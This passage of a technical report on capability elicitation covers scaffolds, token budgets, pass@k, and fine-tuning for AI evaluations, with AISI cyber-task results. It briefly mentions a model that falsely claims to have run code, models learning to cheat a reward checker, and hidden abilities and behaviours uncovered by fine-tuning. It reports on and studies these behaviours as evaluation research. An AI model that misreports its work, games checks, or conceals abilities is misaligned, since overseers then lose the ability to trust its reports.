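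The comparison with ReAct wasn't perfectly controlled, because ReAct had a web browser and the other two scaffolds had a search tool. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to save money, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

Small comparisons can mislead in both directions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, in which GPT-4o's score varied from 40.0% to 66.7%. But when the researchers reran one combination of model and scaffold unchanged, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a change due to chance alone that was half as large as the largest scaffold effect.

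A scaffold that helps on one benchmark may do little on another. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that one small change raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 and a maze test but had small and mixed effects on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

### One shared scaffold, or the best one for each model

To estimate a single model's ceiling, an evaluator should try several scaffolds and keep the best. A sensible minimum is a plain loop, the developer's recommended settings for reasoning and memory, and one scaffold with planning or review. The developer's settings are especially worth trying after the ARC-AGI-3 case, since they take almost no effort to switch on. As with prompts, the evaluator should choose the scaffold on the development set and measure its performance on the test set.

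Ranking several models is harder, because one shared scaffold may suit some of them better than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much this matters from the results of 22 agent benchmarks. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1, and is higher when a ranking would stay the same under new tasks and new scaffolds. For $t$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds it is

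$$R = \frac{V_M}{V_M + V_{MT}/t + V_{MS}/s + V_E/(ts)}.$$

$V_M$ is the variance from lasting differences between the models. $V_{MT}$ and $V_{MS}$ are the variances that arise because some models suit particular tasks or scaffolds, and $V_E$ is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except $V_{MS}/s$, where $s$ is the number of scaffolds. Suppose $V_M$ is 1 and $V_{MS}$ is 0.5. With one scaffold, the reliability can't exceed $1/1.5$, or 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds. With four scaffolds, the limit is $1/1.125$, or 0.89.

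In the real data, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of the models themselves had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. With the benchmarks' scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. Such a leaderboard is therefore more reliable for a company choosing an agent to buy than for a researcher comparing models.

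Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what the ranking is for before they spend money on more tests. If it compares products, each model should run in the scaffold that customers will get. If it compares models, evaluators should run all of them in the same few scaffolds and publish every score, not just the average. If it compares maximum capabilities, each model needs its own best scaffold, and evaluators should at least give every model the same budget, staff time and number of candidate scaffolds. The search still won't be equally thorough for each model, because a team that has worked with one company's models for years will know better what to try on them.

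## Token budgets and repeated attempts

After choosing a scaffold, an evaluator must decide how many tokens each run may use and how many times the model may try each task. A low token limit can hide an ability, just as a missing tool can, because a run that stops halfway through a task counts as a failure. But higher limits cost more, and extra tokens sometimes make answers worse.

Researchers call the computing a model does while it works on a task *test-time compute*, or inference compute. An evaluator can spend more of it in several ways:

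- Longer reasoning lets the model write more intermediate text before each answer or action.
- Longer runs let an agent take more steps, usually with context compaction.
- Resubmission lets the model hand in another answer during the same run.
- Independent attempts start the task afresh, with no memory of earlier tries.
- Selection picks one answer out of several, by a vote or with a *verifier*, which is a program, model or person that checks answers.

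Spending the budget on one long run is *serial* scaling, and dividing it among independent attempts is *parallel* scaling.

Agents use tokens quickly because the model processes the accumulated text again at every step. An agent with 100,000 tokens in its context window uses 10 million tokens in 100 steps, nearly all of them input.

### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

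Evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model tries a task 10 times and succeeds twice. Putting 0.2 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.67, but this method gives answers that are too low on average. For $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, an unbiased estimate is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick only failures. In the example, 56 of the 252 ways to pick 5 attempts out of 10 contain no success, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or 0.78. It is unbiased because any five of the ten attempts are five independent attempts, and the formula averages over every such group. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator and credits it to Mark Chen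 and colleagues (2021).

The formula needs at least $k$ attempts, and preferably many more. With exactly ten attempts, the estimate of pass@10 for a task can only be 1 (at least one attempt succeeded) or 0 (none did).

Evaluators also have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. Suppose one model solves each of two tasks half the time, while another always solves the first task and never the second. Both succeed in 50% of their attempts, but the first model's average pass@5 is 97% and the second model's is 50%.

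### Picking the right attempt

Pass@k overstates usable performance when nobody can tell which attempt is right. In the example, five answers have about a 78% chance of including a correct one, but someone who picks one of the five at random has only a 20% chance of getting a correct answer. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, since random guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. McFadyen and colleagues removed such questions from one of their benchmarks for this reason.

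Pass@k comes much closer to what a user could achieve when the user can reliably check each attempt. For example, a programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether they have got into a system. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

Without such a check, a user can choose the most common answer by vote. Suppose again that 2 of 10 answers are correct. If the other eight all differ, the vote picks the correct answer, but if three share the same mistake, it picks the mistake. More attempts won't help if the model makes one mistake more often than it gets the answer right. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for most software or long reports.

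Another option is a reward model, which is trained to score answers. METR quotes Brown and colleagues (2024), who found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as they increased the number of samples ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic check, majority voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples. The gap between pass@k and usable performance can therefore widen as $k$ grows.

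Repeated attempts also give a verifier more chances to accept an incorrect answer. If it wrongly accepts a share $f$ of incorrect answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of $N$ incorrect answers is $1-(1-f)^N$. McFadyen and colleagues checked the model that graded one of their benchmarks and found one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186. At that rate, rounded up to 0.05%, the chance of a false acceptance would be at most 0.5% over 10 attempts and 4.9% over 100. A verifier that wrongly accepted 5% of incorrect answers would accept at least one of 10 in 40% of cases.

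### AISI's study of larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, mostly from AISI, published their study in June 2026. They tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Besides Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, they used FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) and the hard subset of HealthBench (medical conversations, which a model grades against physicians' criteria).

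All the models ran in the same simple scaffold, with context compaction and up to 999 submissions per run. Each model tried each task ten times. In five of the runs, the scaffold gave *oracle feedback*: it reported whether each submission was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The scaffold ended a run early if a separate model judged at least three consecutive submissions to be equivalent.

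The researchers compared scores at these large budgets with scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
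| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is fragile because it covers only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so models solved fewer than two more tasks on average. The tasks are also public, and newer models may have seen them in training. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam covers more tasks but depends heavily on feedback. It was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without.

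The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the researchers measured them from the top of the typical range of token budgets. For Terminal-Bench, that range begins at about 0.9 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. An evaluator who used one of the smaller published budgets could therefore have substantially underestimated a model's capabilities. The study also used the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, many of which Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed.

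The flat result on HealthBench is weak evidence of what a model could do with 10 million tokens of useful work. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and none used up its budget. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the scaffold may have given them no good way to improve an answer.

The study also used hacking data that AISI had already collected, all with oracle feedback. In one set, ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. In these tasks, an agent proves that it has solved a security problem by finding a hidden string. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. The other set came from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than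 30 million tokens.

AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task with the time a skilled person would take, using its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. Tasks that would take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and tasks lasting weeks needed billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so evaluators should give longer tasks larger budgets.

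A larger budget doesn't help with all security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that spending more raised success on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but didn't meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching security records. Agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the crucial evidence.

### Larger gains for newer models

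On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer models generally kept improving with larger budgets. Across the benchmarks, the newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, which included the capture-the-flag tasks. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

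A low budget can make progress look slower than it is. AISI estimated each model's time horizon on its cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's usual 50%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

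More tokens can't fully make up for a weaker model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off in every release period it examines, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any token budget. The newest model in the main AISI experiment dates from March 2026, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to later models.

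### Resubmission and parallel attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also tested two ways of giving a model more chances. The middle columns of this table show how much the success rate rose from the first submission to its highest level in a run. The last column shows the change when they split the same total budget among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. All figures are percentage points.

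| Benchmark | Resubmission without feedback | Resubmission with oracle feedback | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark, but feedback had a statistically significant effect only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On most benchmarks, a few submissions produced most of the gain. FrontierMath and HealthBench reached 90% of their gain within three submissions, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. Terminal-Bench took 5 with feedback and 14 without.

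Even when the model received no feedback, the scoring relied on the answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A model could replace a correct answer with a wrong one and still get credit. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they found it. A small pilot suggested that having a model choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

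Oracle feedback is realistic when the intended user could check answers in a similar way. Someone attacking a computer can see whether the attack worked, so a test without feedback may underestimate what they could do. Someone asking an obscure scholarly question usually has no answer key, so they should expect less than the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

Parallel attempts helped most on the two benchmarks that required only a written answer. On HealthBench, ten runs sharing a token budget beat a single run with the same total budget once that total passed about 23,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the threshold was about 219,000 tokens. On the other three benchmarks, the budget had to reach several million tokens, because an agent with a tenth of a small budget can't get far into a programming task.

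Noisy grading may explain part of the large HealthBench gain. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models regrade a sample of answers. Where those two roughly agreed, the original grader had scored 17% of submissions too high by more than 0.2 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and 18% too low by the same margin. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average. But pass@10 counts the best of ten attempts, so a score that is too high can create a success that a score that is too low on another attempt won't remove. If the errors were independent, about 84% of tasks would have at least one such inflated score among ten attempts. The researchers found that errors tended to cluster on particular questions, which would make the effect smaller.

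Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The agreement across benchmarks is better evidence than the FrontierMath result alone, because with 12 tasks and at most ten runs each, one lucky run can change a model's pass@10 by 8.3 points. Newer models solve more tasks in a single run, so other attempts have fewer left to solve, and the hard tasks that remain may need more tokens than a short run allows.

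An evaluator testing a recent agent should usually extend single runs before adding attempts. For short written answers, extra attempts are worth trying at much smaller token budgets.

### The slope at the cap

If the success rate is still rising when runs reach the token limit, or cap, a larger budget would probably reveal more. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

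where $y$ is the percentage of successes within a given number of tokens. Dividing by $\log_{10} 2$, or about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase. Suppose a model has solved 60% of its tasks by 5 million tokens and 62% by the cap of 10 million. The slope is $2/0.301$, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase. If growth continued at that rate, 20 million tokens would bring the score to about 64%.

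The researchers treat a slope below 1 point as levelling off. By that rule, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap.

A slope of 1 point corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points in the second half of the budget. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two late successes are enough to exceed that gain. With FrontierMath's 12 tasks, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5 points. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs succeeded late and read those runs to check that the successes were real.

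A low slope doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. Runs may have stopped because of a time limit or repeated answers, and a plateau with one scaffold may disappear with another.

Taking all these scores from the same long runs saves money, but it can distort the scores at smaller budgets. METR points out that agents, like people, may work differently when they have a day than when they have a week. A model given 10 million tokens might spend the first million exploring, even if it would go straight for an answer with a budget of only 1 million. Its score at 1 million tokens would then be too low, and the gain from the larger budget would look too big. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice, but recommends telling agents their budget and how the test scores them.

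### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The success curves in the AISI study can never fall, because a run counts as a success from its first correct submission onward. So the curves can't show whether further reasoning would have made the model abandon a correct answer.

More reasoning lowers accuracy in some cases. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant mathematics. When the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85–90%. In their reasoning, models got distracted, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractions.

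Gema and colleagues also ran the models without setting a reasoning length and compared their shorter and longer answers to the same question. With five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini did better when the researchers requested more reasoning, but when they didn't set a length, its longer answers were less accurate.

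The researchers designed these tasks to cause problems and found no such decline on several standard arithmetic benchmarks. But *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work by other researchers in which accuracy on ordinary tests rose with the length of reasoning and then fell.

Two later studies report large losses but rely on hindsight. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning of six open models at many points and sampled 16 answers at each. On average, accuracy at the end of reasoning was 9.0 percentage points lower than at the best stopping point, and 64% of the reasoning came after that point. Because the end is one of the stopping points compared, this measure cannot show a gain. Chance also raises the best score, as it does when an evaluator picks the best of many prompts.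 At a true accuracy of 50%, an estimate from 16 answers has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested models that reason about images. Stopping the reasoning at the first point where the model would answer correctly raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. A model that wavered between answers at random would also benefit from this rule, because it uses the answer key to choose when to stop. Caldarella and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation, since models lost correct answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses are easier. Stopping earlier without the answer key shortened the reasoning but didn't prevent these losses.

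A larger token budget can't lower a model's ceiling. In the notation from the start of the report, a larger limit adds set-ups to $E$ and removes none, since the evaluator can still use short reasoning, so $C(E)$ can't fall. But the highest reasoning setting may not give the best score, so evaluators should try several settings on the development set, including no reasoning at all.

### What a large budget costs

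Repeating AISI's capture-the-flag test for one model takes 355 runs (5 for each of 71 tasks). With a limit of 50 million tokens per run, that is at most 17.75 billion tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that a run with this limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At those rates, 355 runs would cost about $3,550, and at most $21,300. The average is probably low because many runs finish early and providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Prices vary between models, so an evaluator should redo the calculation for each one. Each $1 increase in the average price per million tokens raises the maximum cost of the 355 runs by up to $17,750.

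That covers only one set-up, and comparing 20 scaffolds or prompts at the full budget would cost about $71,000 at AISI's average. Evaluators can save money by tuning with small budgets, but the best set-up for a short run may lack the memory or planning that a long run needs. A reasonable compromise is to use small budgets to discard weak set-ups, then compare the last two or three at the full budget on a few development tasks.

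Evaluators can also avoid repeats that add little information. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high at very small budgets, where few attempts succeed, and tends to fall as the budget grows. It rises again when most of the extra money is spent on runs that are already stuck.

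The budget with the lowest cost per success suits a company buying routine work, but it can be too small for a test of dangerous capability. An attacker who needs to break into only one valuable system may be willing to pay $1,000 for a success that costs $50 on easier targets. To account for that attacker, the evaluator should keep raising the budget beyond the one with the lowest cost per success, up to what the attacker could afford.

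## Fine-tuning the model for the test

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can succeed where prompts, scaffolds and bigger budgets fail. *The Elicitation Game* recommends it to any evaluator with the necessary access, and on one code-writing task it was the only method that recovered an ability the researchers had hidden. But training can also teach the model new skills, so the evaluator still has to work out whether a higher score reflects an ability the original model already had.

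### Training on answers and training on rewards

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the evaluator collects tasks with good answers, called demonstrations, and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Demonstrations can come from human experts, the model's own best attempts, or a stronger model (*distillation*). For an agent, a demonstration is the full transcript of a successful run.

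Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, often billions of them. A *low-rank adapter*, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 under the name LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trainable correction. If one of the model's tables of weights, $W$, has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. That means training $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, it is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. A complete adapter in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) had 3,407,872 trainable numbers. Adapters need less memory than full fine-tuning, and an evaluator can keep a separate one for each test. But a small adapter may not have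 room for everything a difficult skill requires.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no worked answers. The model attempts each task several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. When the check is automatic, as with a mathematical answer or a set of software tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A common version, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and its *advantage*, which controls how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

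$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. With two successes in eight attempts, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and training gets no signal from that task. A model that solves a task once in 256 attempts on average will produce a success in only about 3% of such groups.

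The evaluator needs tasks that the model sometimes solves, and a checker without loopholes. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model that could already cheat may learn to cheat more often.

### Choosing between training and a better scaffold

Reading the transcripts usually helps the evaluator choose a method. If the model refuses, stops too early or writes its tool calls in the wrong format, fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations will probably help more than adding instructions. If it solves a task only occasionally, and a program can check the result, reinforcement learning is a reasonable choice. If it lacks a file, a search tool or a memory of its earlier work, the evaluator should fix the scaffold first, because training won't supply what is missing.

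Helpful-only models are also convenient. Redwood Research points out that developers can prompt one for many different evaluations, whereas capability-specific fine-tuning requires training for each dangerous task. This training can optimise a *soft prompt*, a set of numbers that takes the place of written instructions, and leave the original weights unchanged.

An evaluator who both fine-tunes a model and builds a scaffold for it should normally settle the scaffold first, then train the model inside it. Otherwise the model may learn behaviors that suit a different set of tools.

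### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Suppose fine-tuning on 200 chemistry questions raises a model's score on new questions from 30% to 70%. The model may already have had the necessary chemistry knowledge and needed only to learn what sort of answer the evaluator wanted, or the 200 questions may have taught it some chemistry.

A team that holds the weights can reach 70% whether the model already had the knowledge or training supplied it, though the data and computing they need may differ greatly. The source of the knowledge matters more for users who can only write prompts. One of them might find a prompt that brings out knowledge the model already had, but if training supplied it, the 70% score overstates what they could get.

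*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, approaches the question by measuring how little training is enough. The researchers trained a few randomly chosen parameters (the trainable numbers in a model). They then compared the result with the pretrained model and with a fully fine-tuned one. If those models score $s_0$ and $s_{\text{full}}$, and training $m$ parameters gives a score of $s_m$, the share of the gap recovered is

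$$\frac{s_m - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}.$$

Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 20% to 80%, for example, the smaller number of parameters would raise it to at most 50% and the larger number to 77%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered across several task types, model sizes and model families.

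A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Training can hardly have fitted much knowledge of chemistry or mathematics into that space, so most of the recovered ability must have been in the model already. The 50% figure is a best case, though, and some of the gap may have been due to answer format. A pretrained model that hasn't learned to follow instructions can fail a question simply because it continues the text in some other way.

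### Excess description length

Instead of counting parameters, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count how much useful information the model takes from its training data. They start from the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts an answer. If a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the correct answer $y$ to question $x$ a probability of $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the loss in bits is

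$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A correct answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter costs 2.

The evaluator trains the model on $n$ examples in turn and records the loss on each one just before the model learns from it. The parameters before example $i$ are $\theta_{i-1}$, and the final parameters are $\theta^*$. Afterwards the evaluator measures the finished model's average loss on new questions of the same kind, $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$. The *excess description length*, or EDL, is

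$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

It is the model's total loss during training minus the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of new questions.

Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code that is short when the model gives the answer a high probability and long when it doesn't, and both update their copies after each answer. The first term in the formula is the length of her whole message. The second term subtracts the part due to unpredictability that training can't remove. The result is the amount of information that went into the model and helps it with new questions.

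In the simplest toy case, there are 100 questions with four options each, and somebody has chosen the "correct" options at random. The best a model can do is give each option a probability of one quarter, so encoding each answer takes 2 bits, or 200 bits in total. The finished model does no better on new questions, so the answers to 100 of those also take 200 bits. The EDL is $200 - 200 = 0$.

More passes through the data don't raise the EDL. The model may memorise the 100 answers, but the first term counts only the first pass. If memorising makes the model confidently wrong about new questions, and its test loss rises to 2.5 bits, the EDL falls to $200 - 250 = -50$. A clearly negative EDL therefore suggests that training has damaged the model's predictions.

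Now suppose the answers follow a rule, and two models both start at 2 bits per question and finish at 0.1. For simplicity, assume each model improves in a single jump. If the first model jumps after 5 examples, its EDL is $5 \times 1.9$, or 9.5 bits. If the second jumps after 60, its EDL is 114 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first took in far less information. Roughly, 9.5 bits are enough to pick out one of 700 methods that a model can already use, but usually far too few to describe a new one.

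In real training data, elicitation and teaching differ in how the EDL per example changes as the evaluator adds examples. When fine-tuning elicits an existing ability, the EDL per example falls from the start, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, the EDL per example may rise at first, since a model may have to see many parts of a skill before it can use any of them on new questions. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments on arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning in which elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In one test that Donoway and colleagues describe, a model first learned multiplication. Training it on a related task, which had previously looked like teaching, then looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell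 by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

EDL can also show that an adapter is too small. According to Donoway and colleagues, adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01–0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. For the adapter with 3.4 million parameters, the elicitation range is about 34,000 to 340,000 bits. These thresholds are empirical, with no theory behind them, so a careful evaluator would still train a larger adapter and compare.

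EDL has limits as a test of whether a model already had an ability. It depends on the training method, and so far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. Learning the answer format can produce a burst of EDL early in training, which is why Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer. A low EDL also doesn't prove that the model had a hidden skill, because a simple new rule, such as always giving the letter after the correct one, might take very few bits to teach.

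Comparing how readily a model picks up different behaviours can help here. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained only part of an adapter and checked which behaviours the model picked up. Their clearest case was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which under certain prompts claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. Training the same share produced neither of two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. This difference was hidden when all the parameters were trained, and training too few had no effect.

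This method tests for tendencies that the model could easily act on, such as lying about code. It may work less well for difficult skills. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses something.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same question has divided researchers who study reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training,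 while pass@256 fell.

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

The base models' success at large $k$ could come from lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard arithmetic problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The check was small, but the same crossover appeared on programming tasks, where guesses rarely pass the tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast,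 a model distilled from the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. An evaluator who uses a stronger model's demonstrations may therefore be partly measuring capabilities that the demonstrations added.

In replies published the same year, Wen and colleagues found that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning when the score takes into account the reasoning as well as the final answer, and *ProRL* reported that longer, carefully controlled training could extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had solved were no longer solved, so a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. When the researchers restricted training updates to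 problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

The largest numbers on this side come from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They first found out which problems a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts, or could barely solve. In each of three rounds, they trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 such problems and then used reinforcement learning. The table gives the average pass@256 over three mathematics benchmarks:

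| Model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | With teacher and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

The curriculum raised the average by 9.8 points, and plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The trained models also failed 38 problems they had previously solved, which left 350 cases unsolved. If these changes were due to chance alone, the gains and losses should have been about equal.

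The method includes a teacher, which Yue and colleagues would expect to help, so these gains don't show what reinforcement learning can do by itself. Some starting scores also look implausibly low. The DeepSeek model, which its developer trained to reason, solved none of the AIME 2024 competition problems with one attempt and only 15.2% of the easier MATH500. A short token limit or a bad parser could cause that, and training might then have fixed the format. The counts of unsolved problems also don't always match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86.

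*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. A long solution works only if every step does, so small improvements in accuracy on each step multiply. If a model gets each of 40 steps right 80% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the solution about once in 7,500 attempts, and 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises that accuracy to 95%, without teaching any new kind of step, the model succeeds about once in 8 attempts.

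Sceptics have kept finding evidence that training changes little inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training altered the model's final choice of output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and cites a formal argument that this kind of training can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts, so whether a model "has" an ability depends partly on how many attempts one allows.

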